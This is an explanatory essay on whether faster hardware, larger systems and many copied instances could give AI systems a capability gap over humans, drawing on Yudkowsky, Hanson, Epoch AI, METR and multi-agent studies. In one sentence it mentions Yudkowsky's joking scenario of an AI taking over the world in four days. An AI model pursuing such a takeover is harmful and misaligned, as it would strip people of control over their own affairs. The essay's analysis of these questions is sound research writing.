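Many small improvements can add up to a large gain. In a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, volunteers made 82 improvements from May 2024 onwards and cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* gives the total speed-up as 33 times, an average of 4.4 per cent per improvement. Because the contest uses a small model, it doesn't show how many of these improvements would also work in a large one.

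Steady progress can also look sudden on a particular test. ARC-AGI-3 scores went from 0.5 to 30 per cent in about four months, then to 62.7 per cent about six weeks later on the standard harness. As odds (the score divided by its shortfall from 100 per cent), they grew roughly threefold per month in both periods. Three scores from different models can't establish a trend, but they are compatible with smooth improvement through the steep part of an S-shaped curve. Marcus makes a similar point about Mythos, whose time horizon alarmed many people although its score on the Epoch index was close to the existing trend.

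The best evidence of a recent acceleration comes from a single company, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. METR spent eleven weeks there and published its findings in November 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic's own index showed its models improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the 19 months before (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in compute was not the cause. It attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to researchers' use of AI, though it considered that share very uncertain.

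If METR is right, scale alone can't explain the change in pace. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful, so outsiders have to rely heavily on METR's judgement. In addition, the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

Whether this looks like a jump depends on which models are included. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi thinks one could argue from released models alone that there was a single step at Mythos and progress was otherwise unchanged. But he argues that Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out and make a continuing acceleration more likely. Epoch's steady trend of 14 points a year is compatible with his view, since it tracks the best released model from any developer, and one company can speed up without changing that trend much.

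Progress on tests may also overstate progress in ordinary work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that models can complete only much shorter tasks in real research than METR's tests suggest. Naam finds that the length of tasks models could complete with 80 per cent success in OpenAI's internal work grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's chart predicted.

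## Speed and size of artificial hardware

Neurons fire around 100 times a second, while an ordinary computer processor can do about a billion operations a second, one after another. The fastest human nerve fibres carry signals at roughly 100 metres a second, while light in an optical fibre travels at about 200 million metres a second. Because both ratios exceed a million, some people expect artificial minds to think a million times faster than humans. Artificial hardware can also be much larger than a skull. These differences in speed and size are much larger than the threefold difference in size between human and chimpanzee brains, but neither converts directly into a capability gap.

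### Why a faster clock doesn't make thinking equally fast

The language model GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, and a network of its kind needs about two operations per parameter for each token, or about 350 billion operations. A processor that did a billion operations per second, one at a time, would take almost six minutes to produce one token. AI chips avoid this delay by doing huge numbers of operations at once, much as a brain does.

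Fetching a model's parameters often takes longer than doing the arithmetic with them. In most systems the parameters sit in separate memory chips, and the processor has to read them again for each token it generates. If a model needs 100 gigabytes of parameters per token and its memory can deliver 3,000 gigabytes a second, it can't generate more than 30 tokens a second, however fast its arithmetic is. Cerebras' *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (2026) describes this as the bottleneck for large models on conventional chips. Cerebras builds each of its chips from a whole silicon wafer, with 44 gigabytes of memory beside the processing cores.

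A model's writing speed is a better guide to how fast it works than the clock speed of its chips. In November 2026 Artificial Analysis measured GPT-6 Astra at 45 to 49 tokens a second. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives 52.8 tokens a second for Claude Opus 5, with a fast mode about 2.5 times as fast. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) describes a limited service that runs the older GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras chips at up to 750 tokens a second. The table converts these rates to words, at about three-quarters of an English word per token, and adds typical human speeds.

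| | Words a minute (approximate) |
|---|---|
| Person speaking | 150 |
| Person reading silently | 240 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2,100 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2,400 |
| Claude Opus 5, fast mode | 5,900 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | Up to 34,000 |

Astra writes about 14 times as fast as a person speaks, and Ultrafast can write over 200 times as fast. These are big advantages, but far smaller than a ratio of ten million. They are also only a rough guide to thinking speed, because much of a model's output is reasoning that the user never reads, and a person may think for a minute before saying one sentence.

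The time a model takes to finish a task depends on how much it writes as well as how fast. Artificial Analysis found that Astra took 19.2 minutes per task at maximum effort and 3.1 minutes at low effort. Its writing speed hardly changes with the effort setting, but it wrote about five times as many tokens at maximum effort. METR's time horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not on the model's speed, so a model with a three-hour horizon may finish a three-hour task in minutes.

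### Serial depth

Yudkowsky treats time as an economic resource, defined as the ability of events to happen one after another. Nobody could have invented the jet plane, for example, before people knew a good deal about engines. Serial depth is the number of steps that can happen in sequence in a given time, each using the result of the last. Adding workers doesn't necessarily increase it, hence the software industry's saying that nine women can't make a baby in one month. Intel, the chip maker, could have afforded twice as many researchers but didn't hire them, and Yudkowsky infers that it expected its best discoveries to depend on earlier ones.

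Neurons fire only about a hundred times a second, so anything a person does in about a second can involve at most a hundred steps in sequence. This is the hundred-step rule, from a 1982 paper by Feldman and Ballard. Someone who recognises a face in half a second has time for about 50 steps. Billions of neurons can work on the face at once, but they can't carry out a billion steps one after another in that time. The rule is rough, since some neurons fire faster, but it would have to be wrong by a factor of millions for brains to match computers in sequential steps per second.

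Yudkowsky estimates that a 2013 processor could run about 10^14 sequential operations in a day. He compares this with an imaginary conversation that began 150,000 years ago and never paused, with one remark every five seconds. That conversation would now contain about 10^12 remarks, a hundredth of the processor's daily total. The two counts measure different things, however, because a remark can convey a whole idea while an operation may only multiply two numbers.

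Transformer layers make a fairer comparison. GPT-3 has 96 layers, which run in order. A 96-layer model that writes 50 tokens a second runs 4,800 layers a second, or 48 times the brain's hundred firings a second. At 750 tokens a second, the ratio is 720. Nobody knows how much neural activity is equivalent to one layer, so these ratios could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Still, they suggest that the advantage in serial depth is much closer to hundreds than to millions.

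Written reasoning lets a model use this depth on one problem. A 96-layer model that has to answer with its next token has 96 layers to work with. If it first writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning, it goes through nearly a million layers, which takes a little over three minutes at 50 tokens a second. A brain would need almost three hours for a million firings in sequence.

A long chain of steps is useful only if mistakes don't ruin it. A system that errs on 1 per cent of steps has an even chance of failing by step 69, and greater speed only makes it fail sooner. But it can use the extra speed to check its work. If it does every step three times and takes the majority answer, its error rate falls from 1 per cent to about 0.03 per cent. With three times the work, it then has an even chance of completing about 2,300 steps without a mistake. This works only if the errors are independent, and a system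 that misunderstands the problem may well make the same mistake all three times.

### How the slowest part limits a project

Most projects include work that faster thinking doesn't shorten, such as waiting for a chemical reaction or a reply. If a fraction *f* of the original time goes on work that becomes *s* times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*).

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. The table shows how much *f* matters.

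| Share that speeds up (*f*) | That share 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

If thinking takes up half of a project's time, making it a hundred times faster only halves the project's length. If it takes up 90 per cent, the same change makes the project about nine times faster. Other work then fills 92 per cent of the remaining time, so speeding up thinking further would help very little.

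OpenAI says that Ultrafast, for example, runs up to 14 times as fast as the standard service, but Cerebras (2026) reports that it finished a set of legal, financial and engineering tasks only 5.6 times as fast as the same model on the standard service. With *s* at 14, the formula gives *f* as about 88 per cent, so even instant output would have completed the tasks less than nine times as fast. But 14 is the maximum speed-up, and if the average was 8, *f* was about 94 per cent and the limit is nearer 16. The results also come from Cerebras, which sells the hardware.

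In another Cerebras test, Ultrafast answered all 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of specialist academic problems, in about 11 hours. Claude Fable 5 took 78 hours, about seven times as long, although Cerebras says Ultrafast generates output eleven times as fast. This test can't isolate the effect of speed, because it compared two models running in different software.

### Experiments, instruments and other people

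Fields differ greatly in how much of their work is thinking. Yudkowsky contrasts mathematics, where progress depends almost entirely on how fast mathematicians think, with high-energy physics, where researchers have to wait for particle accelerators. He suggests that doubling the speed of every astronomer would help little because they would still have to wait for telescope time.

He offers evidence that most research is more like mathematics in this respect. Astronomers schedule every minute on a large telescope, but most laboratories shut at night so that the researchers can sleep. If the instruments were limiting the work, the laboratories would presumably run them all night. That is a good reason to think *f* is high in many fields today, though night shifts are also expensive and unpopular. But *f* might not stay high in a project where thinking had become a hundred times faster.

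If instruments became the bottleneck, people would have a much stronger reason to build faster ones. Yudkowsky points out that nobody can currently buy a researcher a faster brain, so it's no surprise that brains are often the limit and that few people have tried to build the fastest possible instruments. But he accepts that building a new instrument takes much longer than rewriting a program, and that this could slow an AI's progress considerably.

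Researchers might also get more out of the data they already have. Yudkowsky's main example in 2013 was predicting a protein's shape from its chemical sequence. He argued that if pure thought could solve that problem, an AI might soon design proteins that build molecular machines. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted many protein shapes about as accurately as experiments could. This supports his view that a computer could do much of the work, but AlphaFold had learned from well over 100,000 structures that laboratories had spent decades determining. No one has yet built the kind of molecular machines he had in mind. His prediction concerned a far more capable AI, so this isn't a fair test of it, but it does suggest that predicting shapes was only one of several obstacles.

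The time people take to review work and make decisions is also a bottleneck. OpenAI says its researchers often start a batch of experiments in the evening and review the results the next morning, and that Ultrafast is starting to allow several rounds in a working day. Its engineers also use the service to diagnose faults, but they still decide what to deploy. As the model gets faster, the time people take makes up a larger share of the total. A company could remove this delay by no longer reviewing the work, but it would lose the check on mistakes.

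Yudkowsky thought very fast thinking would probably arrive at some stage, but that faster hardware was unlikely to be a main driver of continuing progress, since the serial speed of processors had barely risen since 2004. He expected better algorithms to matter more. In the same paper, he joked about a much more extreme case, an AI that takes over the world in four days and complains that it had to wait 20,000 subjective years for its proteins to arrive. Those figures imply thought roughly 1.8 million times faster than a human's, which is close to the ratio of signal speeds and far above any current output rate.

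### Whether speed can make up for quality

In principle, a slow, simple system can do anything a computer can, given enough time and memory. Yudkowsky imagines an immortal person who can't understand linear algebra but has endless paper tape and never gets bored. This person could simulate John von Neumann by following written rules. The simulated von Neumann would understand linear algebra, but the person still wouldn't. Yudkowsky says an immortal mouse could in principle do the same.

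Simulating von Neumann's brain by hand, following a program on a tape, would take too long to be useful. By one rough estimate, a brain does 10^16 operations a second. At one operation a second, a person would need over 300 million years to simulate one second of his thinking. A person a million times faster would still need over 300 years, and somebody would first have to write the program on the tape.

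Chess gives a more practical measure of how much speed can make up for lower-quality thinking. Yudkowsky writes that Garry Kasparov considered about two moves a second and the computer Deep Blue two billion (the usual figure is nearer 200 million), yet they were closely matched. Deep Blue therefore needed at least a hundred-millionfold advantage in speed to make up for its cruder judgement. Chess is unusually well suited to substituting speed for judgement because its rules are exact and a computer can easily generate every legal move, whereas nobody has a comparable list of possible steps towards a new theory in physics.

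A chimpanzee that thought eleven times as fast could learn the odd-one-out rule in about the time a young child takes, if trials also came faster. But speed would help bonobos with the two coloured squares only if they were slowly improving on that task rather than stuck at chance.

The history of chimpanzees is a crude test of whether speed alone could give a mind new abilities, such as algebra. A population of chimpanzees that lived a thousand times faster would get through a million years of chimpanzee life in a thousand years. Chimpanzees have already had several million years since their ancestors split from ours, and they haven't developed algebra. Wild chimpanzees had no reason to try, so their history doesn't rule out that they could with enough time, but it suggests that speed alone wouldn't get them there soon.

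Speed helps minds much more if they can already accumulate knowledge. In Henrich's model, a group's skill grows or decays a little with each generation. Faster generations speed up that change but don't reverse it, so a group that is losing a skill would only lose it sooner. If AI systems can build on their own discoveries as people do, greater speed could produce a capability gap like the one between the eleventh century and the twenty-first, even if no single system ever had a thought beyond human understanding. The gap would still depend on how quickly the systems could test their ideas.

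### What limits the size of a brain

Larger brains are limited by how well their neurons can communicate, as well as by their energy needs and the difficulty of birth. Signals take over a hundred times longer to cross an elephant's brain than a honeybee's, according to Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence*. Thicker axons, the fibres that carry a neuron's output, would reduce the delay, but doubling an axon's width doubles the energy it uses and makes its signals only about 40 per cent faster. By that rule, doubling the speed requires an axon four times as wide, which uses four times the energy and takes up sixteen times the volume.

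Larger brains also need longer connections, so more of their volume goes to wiring. Brains have evolved to partly limit this by grouping neurons with similar jobs and running fewer long fibres between the groups. Those few long fibres seem to matter a lot. Scientific American describes a 2009 study by van den Heuvel in which people with more direct routes between brain areas tended to have higher IQs, though a correlation can't show that the routes caused the difference.

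Smaller neurons would shorten the distances signals travel, but noise limits how small neurons can be. Neurons produce their pulses by opening ion channels, tiny valves in the cell membrane that heat can also open at random. A thick axon has many channels, so one accidental opening makes no difference. The neuroscientist Simon Laughlin and colleagues calculated that in an axon only 150 to 200 nanometres wide, a single channel can set off a false pulse. The thinnest axons in the brain probably already produce about six false pulses a second, and slightly thinner ones would produce more than a hundred.

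Laughlin expects diminishing returns from larger brains, not a hard limit on their size. Some axons are close to their minimum width, but these calculations neither set a maximum brain size nor show that human brains have reached the point where further growth stops being worthwhile.

### Fifty million brains' worth of power

A data centre can escape many of these limits by using more electricity and space. In September 2026 Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2, in Tennessee, as the largest AI data centre in operation, at about 946 megawatts. By November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranked New Carlisle, an Amazon site that Anthropic uses, first at 1,037 megawatts. That power could run about 52 million human brains at 20 watts each. The order of the two sites is uncertain, because Epoch AI expects only about 80 per cent of its estimates to be within a factor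 of 1.4 of the true value. The figures are the maximum power each site's computers can draw, not what they use.

Power is a poor measure even of computation. Epoch AI also compares sites by how many of Nvidia's H100 chips would give the same peak performance. It projected that in mid-2026 Colossus 2 would have the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s and New Carlisle 820,000. In November, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* still called Colossus 2 the world's largest, so it seems to have more computing capacity than New Carlisle despite having less power.

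An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second, and Colossus 2 can do about 10^21. By Yudkowsky's rough count of 10^16 operations a second for a brain, Colossus 2 does as many operations as about 110,000 brains. It uses as much power as 47 million brains, so on this count a brain does over 400 times as many operations per watt. But nobody knows how many arithmetic operations it takes to match what a synapse does, and the count could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

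More operations don't translate directly into more capability either. Yudkowsky notes that people are terrible at multiplying large numbers, despite all the processing their brains do. A pocket calculator multiplies them instantly with a tiny fraction of the operations. Training compute also has diminishing returns in language models. By Kaplan's formula, using 110,000 times as much reduces a network's loss by only about 44 per cent.

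Few data centres devote all their capacity to one system. Epoch AI points out that a site can split its capacity between many jobs and customers, so the power of the whole site is a poor guide to the size of any one artificial mind. Epoch AI also finds that the record for a site's computing capacity has doubled every seven months since August 2024, more than tripling in a year. The brains of human ancestors took millions of years to grow by about the same factor.

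People also learn using very little energy. A brain that runs on 20 watts for 20 years uses about 3,500 kilowatt-hours, which New Carlisle would use in 12 seconds at full capacity. No developer could train a leading model with so little energy. The comparison leaves out much of what produces an educated adult, however, because evolution shaped the brain and other people built the culture it learns from.

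### Working memory and context length

If Cantlon and Piantadosi are right that a larger working memory gave humans new abilities, artificial systems might have a very large advantage. People can hold only a handful of unrelated items in mind. The nearest equivalent in a language model is its context window, the amount of text it can use at once. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has a window of 1,050,000 tokens, up to 922,000 of which can be input. That much input is roughly 690,000 words, which would take a person about 48 hours to read.

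A model can go back to the exact wording of text in its context window, much as a reader can with an open book. But a reader has to search for a passage, while a transformer's attention heads can compare the current token with thousands of earlier ones in a single step. For a task such as spotting that ABAB repeats AB, the model can easily keep both copies available.

A language model may not be able to use everything in its context window. In the running-total experiment by Sinha and colleagues, even the best model soon made mistakes, although the whole record took up very little space and contained all the information it needed. Newer models may do better, but the length of a context window is only an upper bound on working memory. The ratio between a million tokens and the few items a person can hold in working memory therefore shouldn't count as a capability gap.

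Longer contexts also take more time. Standard attention compares each token with every earlier one, so *n* tokens require about *n*²/2 comparisons. Increasing the context from a thousand tokens to a million raises the number of comparisons a millionfold, from about half a million to about 500 billion.

The delay doesn't always grow that steeply. Epoch AI's *GPT and Claude show different long-context latency scaling* reports how long four models took to begin a reply with reasoning switched off. For two GPT-5.6 models, each additional stretch of text added more delay than the last. For Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5, the delay grew almost in proportion to the length of the text. A model also does a fixed amount of work on each token, which may outweigh the comparisons between tokens until the text is very long. Developers can also change how attention works, so the delay doesn't depend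 on hardware alone.

### Why more chips can make a model slower

The fastest nerve fibres can carry a signal across a brain 15 centimetres wide in about 1.5 milliseconds. A signal could cross a data centre a kilometre wide in about five microseconds, 300 times faster. But in that time a processor that does a billion operations a second could do 5,000 of them, while a neuron would not normally fire even once in the time a signal takes to cross the brain. A data centre is therefore far more spread out than a brain relative to the speed of its parts, and it loses much more of its potential computation to waiting for distant chips.

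Cerebras explains how coordination between chips can limit the speed of a single response. When several chips share the work of each layer, they have to combine their results before the next layer can start. Suppose one chip would need 100 microseconds for a layer, and coordinating *n* chips takes *n* microseconds. The layer then takes 100/*n* + *n* microseconds, which is 20 microseconds with ten chips but 25 with twenty. The extra chips could still serve other users, so the system can do more work in total even though no single answer arrives sooner.

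Cerebras puts a few whole layers on each wafer and passes the result from one wafer to the next, which avoids most of this coordination. A larger network still needs more computation for each token. Techzine's *OpenAI swaps Nvidia for Cerebras with GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark* describes a smaller coding model that writes over 1,000 tokens a second on the same kind of chip, compared with up to 750 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Developers therefore often have to choose between a bigger model and a faster one, and an estimate that assumes the full benefit of both from the same hardware counts some of the advantage twice.

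## Copying minds and pooling what the copies learn

Extra chips can run more copies of a model even when they can't make a single answer arrive sooner. A trained network is a file of numbers, and anyone with the file and enough hardware can start another instance, or running copy, with every skill the first one has. Each new surgeon, by contrast, needs about 25 years of schooling and training. Yudkowsky lists this repeated training among the inefficiencies of human civilisation, and contrasts it with "Xeroxing another copy of Einstein".

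### How many copies the training hardware can run

Every instance needs hardware while it runs. A developer that has just trained a model already has a lot of it, and a short calculation shows how many instances that hardware could support:

1. Running a network with *N* parameters takes about 2*N* operations per token, one multiplication and one addition for each parameter.
2. Training takes about three times as much per token, because the computer also has to work out how each parameter contributed to the error. Training on *D* tokens therefore takes about 6*ND* operations.
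3. If training took a time *T*, the same hardware can do another 6*ND* operations in the next period of length *T*. At 2*N* per token, that is enough to process 3*D* tokens.
4. An instance that processes *r* tokens a second gets through *Tr* tokens in that time, so the hardware can run 3*D*/(*Tr*) instances.

Suppose a developer trains a model on 15 trillion tokens in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. The same hardware can then process 45 trillion tokens in the next 100 days, or 5.2 million a second. That is enough to run about 104,000 instances at 50 tokens a second each. This number doesn't depend on how many parameters the model has, because a larger network needs proportionally more hardware both to train in 100 days and to run.

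By the same figures, one instance would have to run for about 28,500 years to use as much computation as the training did. A surgeon who trains for 25 years and works for 40 spends more than a third of those 65 years training. Both require a lot of training, but a developer can use the results of one training run for far more work.

The count depends on several assumptions, and changing one at a time moves it a long way:

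| Assumption | Instances |
|---|---|
| Original example | 104,000 |
| Hardware runs the model a third as efficiently as it trained it | 35,000 |
| Each instance processes 750 tokens a second | 6,900 |
| Twice as much training data in the same 100 days | 208,000 |
| Developer runs a version with a quarter of the parameters | 417,000 |

The second row is probably closer to normal practice than the first, since chips that generate text often sit idle while data arrives from memory. Long contexts also take up memory and add computation that the 2*N* rule doesn't count. But the 6*ND* rule leaves out reinforcement learning. A developer that used as much computation again on reinforcement learning, within the same 100 days, would need twice the hardware and could run twice as many instances. Using a smaller version, as in the last row, also raises the count because each instance needs less computation,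 but the smaller version may be less capable.

Few developers would use all their hardware this way, because they also need to serve customers and train new models. And 104,000 instances aren't necessarily equivalent to 104,000 experts. The instances can work all 168 hours of the week, about four times as long as most people, but if the model can't do a task, running more copies won't help.

### Whether numbers can make up for quality

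Yudkowsky considers how best to use a fixed amount of computing power to build minds. His informal ranking is "quantity < (size, speed) < quality", where quality means better algorithms. He puts speed above quantity because a fast processor can do the work of ten slow ones by switching between their tasks, but ten slow processors can't speed up steps that have to happen in order.

His case for size is similar. Splitting a processor into ten parts that can barely communicate can never improve its performance and will often make it much worse. He guesses that quadrupling the size of researchers' brains would achieve more than quadrupling the number of researchers, though he admits to "considerable handwaving". For quality, his evidence is that no number of chimpanzees can match a human's intellectual output.

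The ranking seems plausible as a measure of how much each kind of improvement helps, but it leaves out how hard each is to get. A developer can start another instance almost at once, whereas a tenfold faster model may need new chips and a better design may take years to find. So quantity could matter most in practice, at least for a while, even if it helps least per unit of computation. The chimpanzee example is also extreme, since chimpanzees never do algebra. A model that solves a problem one time in a hundred would benefit much more from extra copies.

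Yudkowsky's main test case is a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov played over the internet against a team open to anyone. More than 50,000 people took part at least once, and about 5,000 voted on a typical move. Four young chess stars coordinated the team, and another master advised it. Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves.

The result makes the team look weaker than it was. Yudkowsky thinks it played far better than its best individual members could have, and Kasparov said he had never put so much effort into a game. Kasparov was also reading the team's online discussion, while the team couldn't see his analysis. Yudkowsky notes that this substantially weakens the game as evidence. He also points out that most voters were much worse at chess than Kasparov, whereas a team of AIs could have copied its best player's skill to every other member. The game is therefore a poor guide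 to what thousands of equally strong copies could do.

He sees the same pattern in science, which he believes has gained far more from extra decades than from extra scientists. The number of scientists rose enormously, yet in his judgement the world changed no more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970. The problems may have got harder, or each discovery may have had to wait for the last, and either would limit AI copies as well. Extra scientists may also have added little because scientists cling to old theories until they retire and funders back the wrong work, problems that might not limit AI copies. Yudkowsky concedes that this isn't his field, and he relies on his impression of the pace of progress without measuring it.

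### Hanson's economy of copied minds

The economist Robin Hanson gives more weight to numbers. In 1998 he modelled an economy that could scan human brains and run them as software. He calls these software brains emulations, or "ems". According to Yudkowsky, the model's key feature is that computers can be freely converted into skilled workers.

A textbook production formula shows why that would matter. Suppose output is *K*^(1/3) × *L*^(2/3), where *K* is the stock of machines and *L* the number of workers. Doubling both doubles output, but doubling the machines alone raises it by only 26 per cent, because the same people have to operate them all. New workers take about twenty years to raise, but if workers can run on computers, money spent on machines buys labour too. Hanson concluded that the world economy, which now doubles about every fifteen years, might then double somewhere between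 every month and every year.

Hanson supports this with history, arguing that humans, farming and industry each brought much faster growth and that another such change may be due. Yudkowsky replies that other people choose different historical comparisons and get different answers, and that nobody knows enough to predict a doubling time so precisely. He also objects that the model leaves out minds that are faster, larger or better designed, and so predicts too little change. Hanson answers that leaving a factor out of a model doesn't imply that the factor is negligible.

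Both criticisms seem fair, but the model's conclusion depends most on what the copies can do. An emulation of a whole human brain could presumably do any mental work its original did. If a language model can do only some jobs, adding computers to run it adds only some kinds of labour, and the remaining work would limit growth much as slow experiments limit a fast thinker.

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints a 2008 exchange in which Hanson gives another reason why the number of minds matters. His example is Douglas Engelbart, whose team built tools meant to help it build better tools. In 1968 the team showed the public the first computer mouse, along with hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart understood where computing was going long before most people, but the tools didn't make his team radically more productive, and he lost most of his funding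 in the early 1970s. Hanson argues that useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that these usually come from a large community of builders and users.

A hundred thousand AI instances might supply many small insights without any outside community. But much of what a real community contributes comes from its members' different needs and backgrounds, and identical copies start with the same knowledge and blind spots.

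### Repeated attempts and shared mistakes

The simplest use of many copies is to give them all the same problem. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, 100 attempts give a 63 per cent chance of at least one success, and 500 give a 99 per cent chance.

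In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown and colleagues (2024) tested whether repeated attempts can make up for a weaker model, using models that are now old. One model fixed 15.9 per cent of a set of real software faults on the first attempt. With 250 attempts at each fault, it fixed 56 per cent at least once. The best system of the time fixed 43 per cent in a single attempt, so in this case repeated attempts did make up for lower quality.

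The gain was still much smaller than the formula predicts. If every fault had been equally hard, ten independent attempts would have fixed 82 per cent of them, but 250 attempts fixed only 56 per cent. The model evidently had a good chance of fixing some faults and almost no chance of fixing others, and repeated attempts help little with the hardest ones.

Someone also has to find the right answer among the wrong ones. A programmer can run tests to see which fix works, but many problems have no such test. On a set of mathematics problems, Brown's team found that going from 100 attempts to 10,000 raised the share of problems with at least one correct answer from 83 to 98 per cent. The team also tried choosing a final answer by majority vote or with a second model that scored the attempts. Even with the method that improved most, the extra attempts raised the share of problems answered correctly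 only from 40.5 to 41.4 per cent.

Voting works only if the right answer is the most popular. When 101 independent voters choose between two possible answers, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time if each voter is right 60 per cent of the time, but only about 2 per cent of the time if each is right 40 per cent of the time.

Copies of a model don't make mistakes independently. Developers usually add some randomness to the choice of each token, so two instances may try different methods, but both share any false belief stored in the parameters. Two doctors who trained at different hospitals are less likely to share a mistake. Giving instances different instructions or sources can reduce shared mistakes, and so can using a different model.

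*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) models the effect of these shared failures. Suppose a model fails on 10 per cent of attempts, and three-tenths of those failures have a cause that affects every copy. Extra copies can't bring the failure rate below 3 per cent, even with a perfect way to choose the best answer. Letting one agent think for longer also stops helping at some point. If that agent's failure rate levels off at 5 per cent, enough copies will do better with the same total computation, but if it levels off at 2 per cent, the single agent will eventually do better.

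### One agent against a group

An AI agent is a model that works in repeated steps, using tools and responding to the results. A group of agents can divide a task instead of each attempting all of it. Groups often outperformed single agents in early comparisons, but many of those comparisons gave the group more computation.

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compared a single agent with a group of agents given the same budget of reasoning tokens. The questions required linking several facts, such as where the director of a certain film was born. The single agent did as well as the group or better. Tran and Kiela explain this with the data processing inequality, a theorem which implies that an agent working from another agent's summary can't recover anything the summary left out.

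The theorem favours a single agent only if that agent makes full use of its context. Groups became competitive when the single agent used its context badly or the group had more computation. Tran and Kiela also found that faults in standard tests, and in how some services limit reasoning, had made groups look better than they were.

Whether a group of agents does better than a single agent depends heavily on the task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared one agent with four kinds of group in 260 configurations, keeping the tools, instructions and computation the same. In financial analysis, a group with a central coordinator scored 80.8 per cent higher than the single agent. Agents that exchanged messages directly did 9.2 per cent better than the single agent at finding information on the web. In a planning game, where each step constrains the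 next, every kind of group did worse than the single agent, by between 39 and 70 per cent.

Groups tended to do worse than one agent once the single agent could solve more than 45 per cent of a task's problems. There was less left to gain, and coordination still used up part of the budget. The 45 per cent figure is a rough guide, because the formula behind it explained only about 37 per cent of the variation in results on data it hadn't been fitted to, though it correctly identified the best arrangement in 87 per cent of new configurations.

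Checking made a large difference here too. By Kim and colleagues' measure, agents that worked separately and simply combined their results amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for agents with a coordinator that checked their work first.

Some tasks suit groups very well. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* cites a system that completed a million-step task without an error by giving agents one step at a time. To have an even chance of success, a system must fail on fewer than about 0.00007 per cent of steps. Seven agents that each fail on 1 per cent of steps could achieve this by voting on every step, provided their errors were independent, because the majority would then be wrong on about 0.00003 per cent of steps. The method requires someone to divide the task into small steps in advance, which is rarely possible in research.

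These studies are mostly about how to divide a fixed amount of computation. A developer that can run 100,000 instances doesn't have to choose between giving the same small amount of computation to one agent or to a group. It can give one agent as much time to think as is useful, then use the remaining computation for other approaches or other problems. Even if one agent is the most efficient choice for a single question, 100,000 agents can work through far more separate questions.

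### Pooling what separate copies learn

Training already pools what many copies learn. In a large training run, many groups of chips each hold a copy of the same network and process different text. Each group calculates how the parameters should change, and the system averages these changes and applies the result to every copy. If each group processes the same amount of text, the average is the same change that one copy would have calculated from all the text. But the copies may have to exchange billions of numbers at every step.

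Merging is harder after copies have learned separately for weeks. Suppose four copies of a network each learn a different skill by changing different parameters. If a developer averages the four networks, each change shrinks to a quarter of its size, which may be too small for any of the skills to work. Adding the changes together would preserve them in full in this example, but in other cases two copies may have changed the same parameter in opposite directions, and those changes would offset each other.

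Merging can still work well when the copies have learned similar things. In *Model soups*, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) averaged the weights of image classifiers that had started from the same network and trained on the same task with different settings. The merged classifier was more accurate than the best single one. This doesn't show that a developer could merge a copy that had learned law with one that had learned chemistry.

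The shared starting point is important because two networks that began from different random numbers may store the same knowledge in different places. The seventh unit in one might do the job of the twelfth in the other, so averaging them unit by unit would scramble what both had learned.

Agents can pool much of what they learn without changing their parameters, by writing notes in shared files. This works immediately, and people can read the notes. But reading them takes up context. If 104,000 instances each wrote a 1,000-token note every day, the notes would fill GPT-6 Astra's context window about a hundred times over, so each instance could read only about 1 per cent of them. Some system would have to choose which notes each instance saw, and a mistake in a widely read note could mislead thousands of instances at once. Agents that share too little can form different pictures of their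 situation. Kim and colleagues cite a finding that after ten interactions, agents' pictures overlapped by only 34 per cent.

A deployed model's parameters normally stay fixed while it works, so whatever an instance learns on a job is lost when its context closes, unless someone saves it. Developers can train the next version on the saved records. Reinforcement learning does something similar when it adjusts one network using the successes of many copies. But new training can damage old skills, and, as with repeated attempts, developers have to know which attempts succeeded in order to spread only correct lessons.

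Yudkowsky imagines an AI that analyses one aspect of a problem, copies its state of mind to a hundred others to explore variations, and then combines their discoveries into a single state of mind. The copying is already possible, because a language model's working state consists of its context and some stored calculations, which a computer can copy to as many instances as it has room for. There is no comparably reliable way to merge what the instances learn into a single state, so they generally have to report back in text, as people do.

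Some of a skill is lost whenever one person learns it from another, and in a small population these losses can make the skill disappear. Copying a network avoids these losses, but exact copying adds nothing new. The copies can improve on the original only if they have different experiences or try different things, and if their improvements reach the other copies.

### Agents at work inside Anthropic

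AI companies already run many agents at once. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026 on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. They made more than a billion decisions that month, or roughly one per agent every 80 seconds.

Anthropic says that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development. On the company's scale, "leads" means that AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that Claude wasn't fully autonomous in any of the work the company measured.

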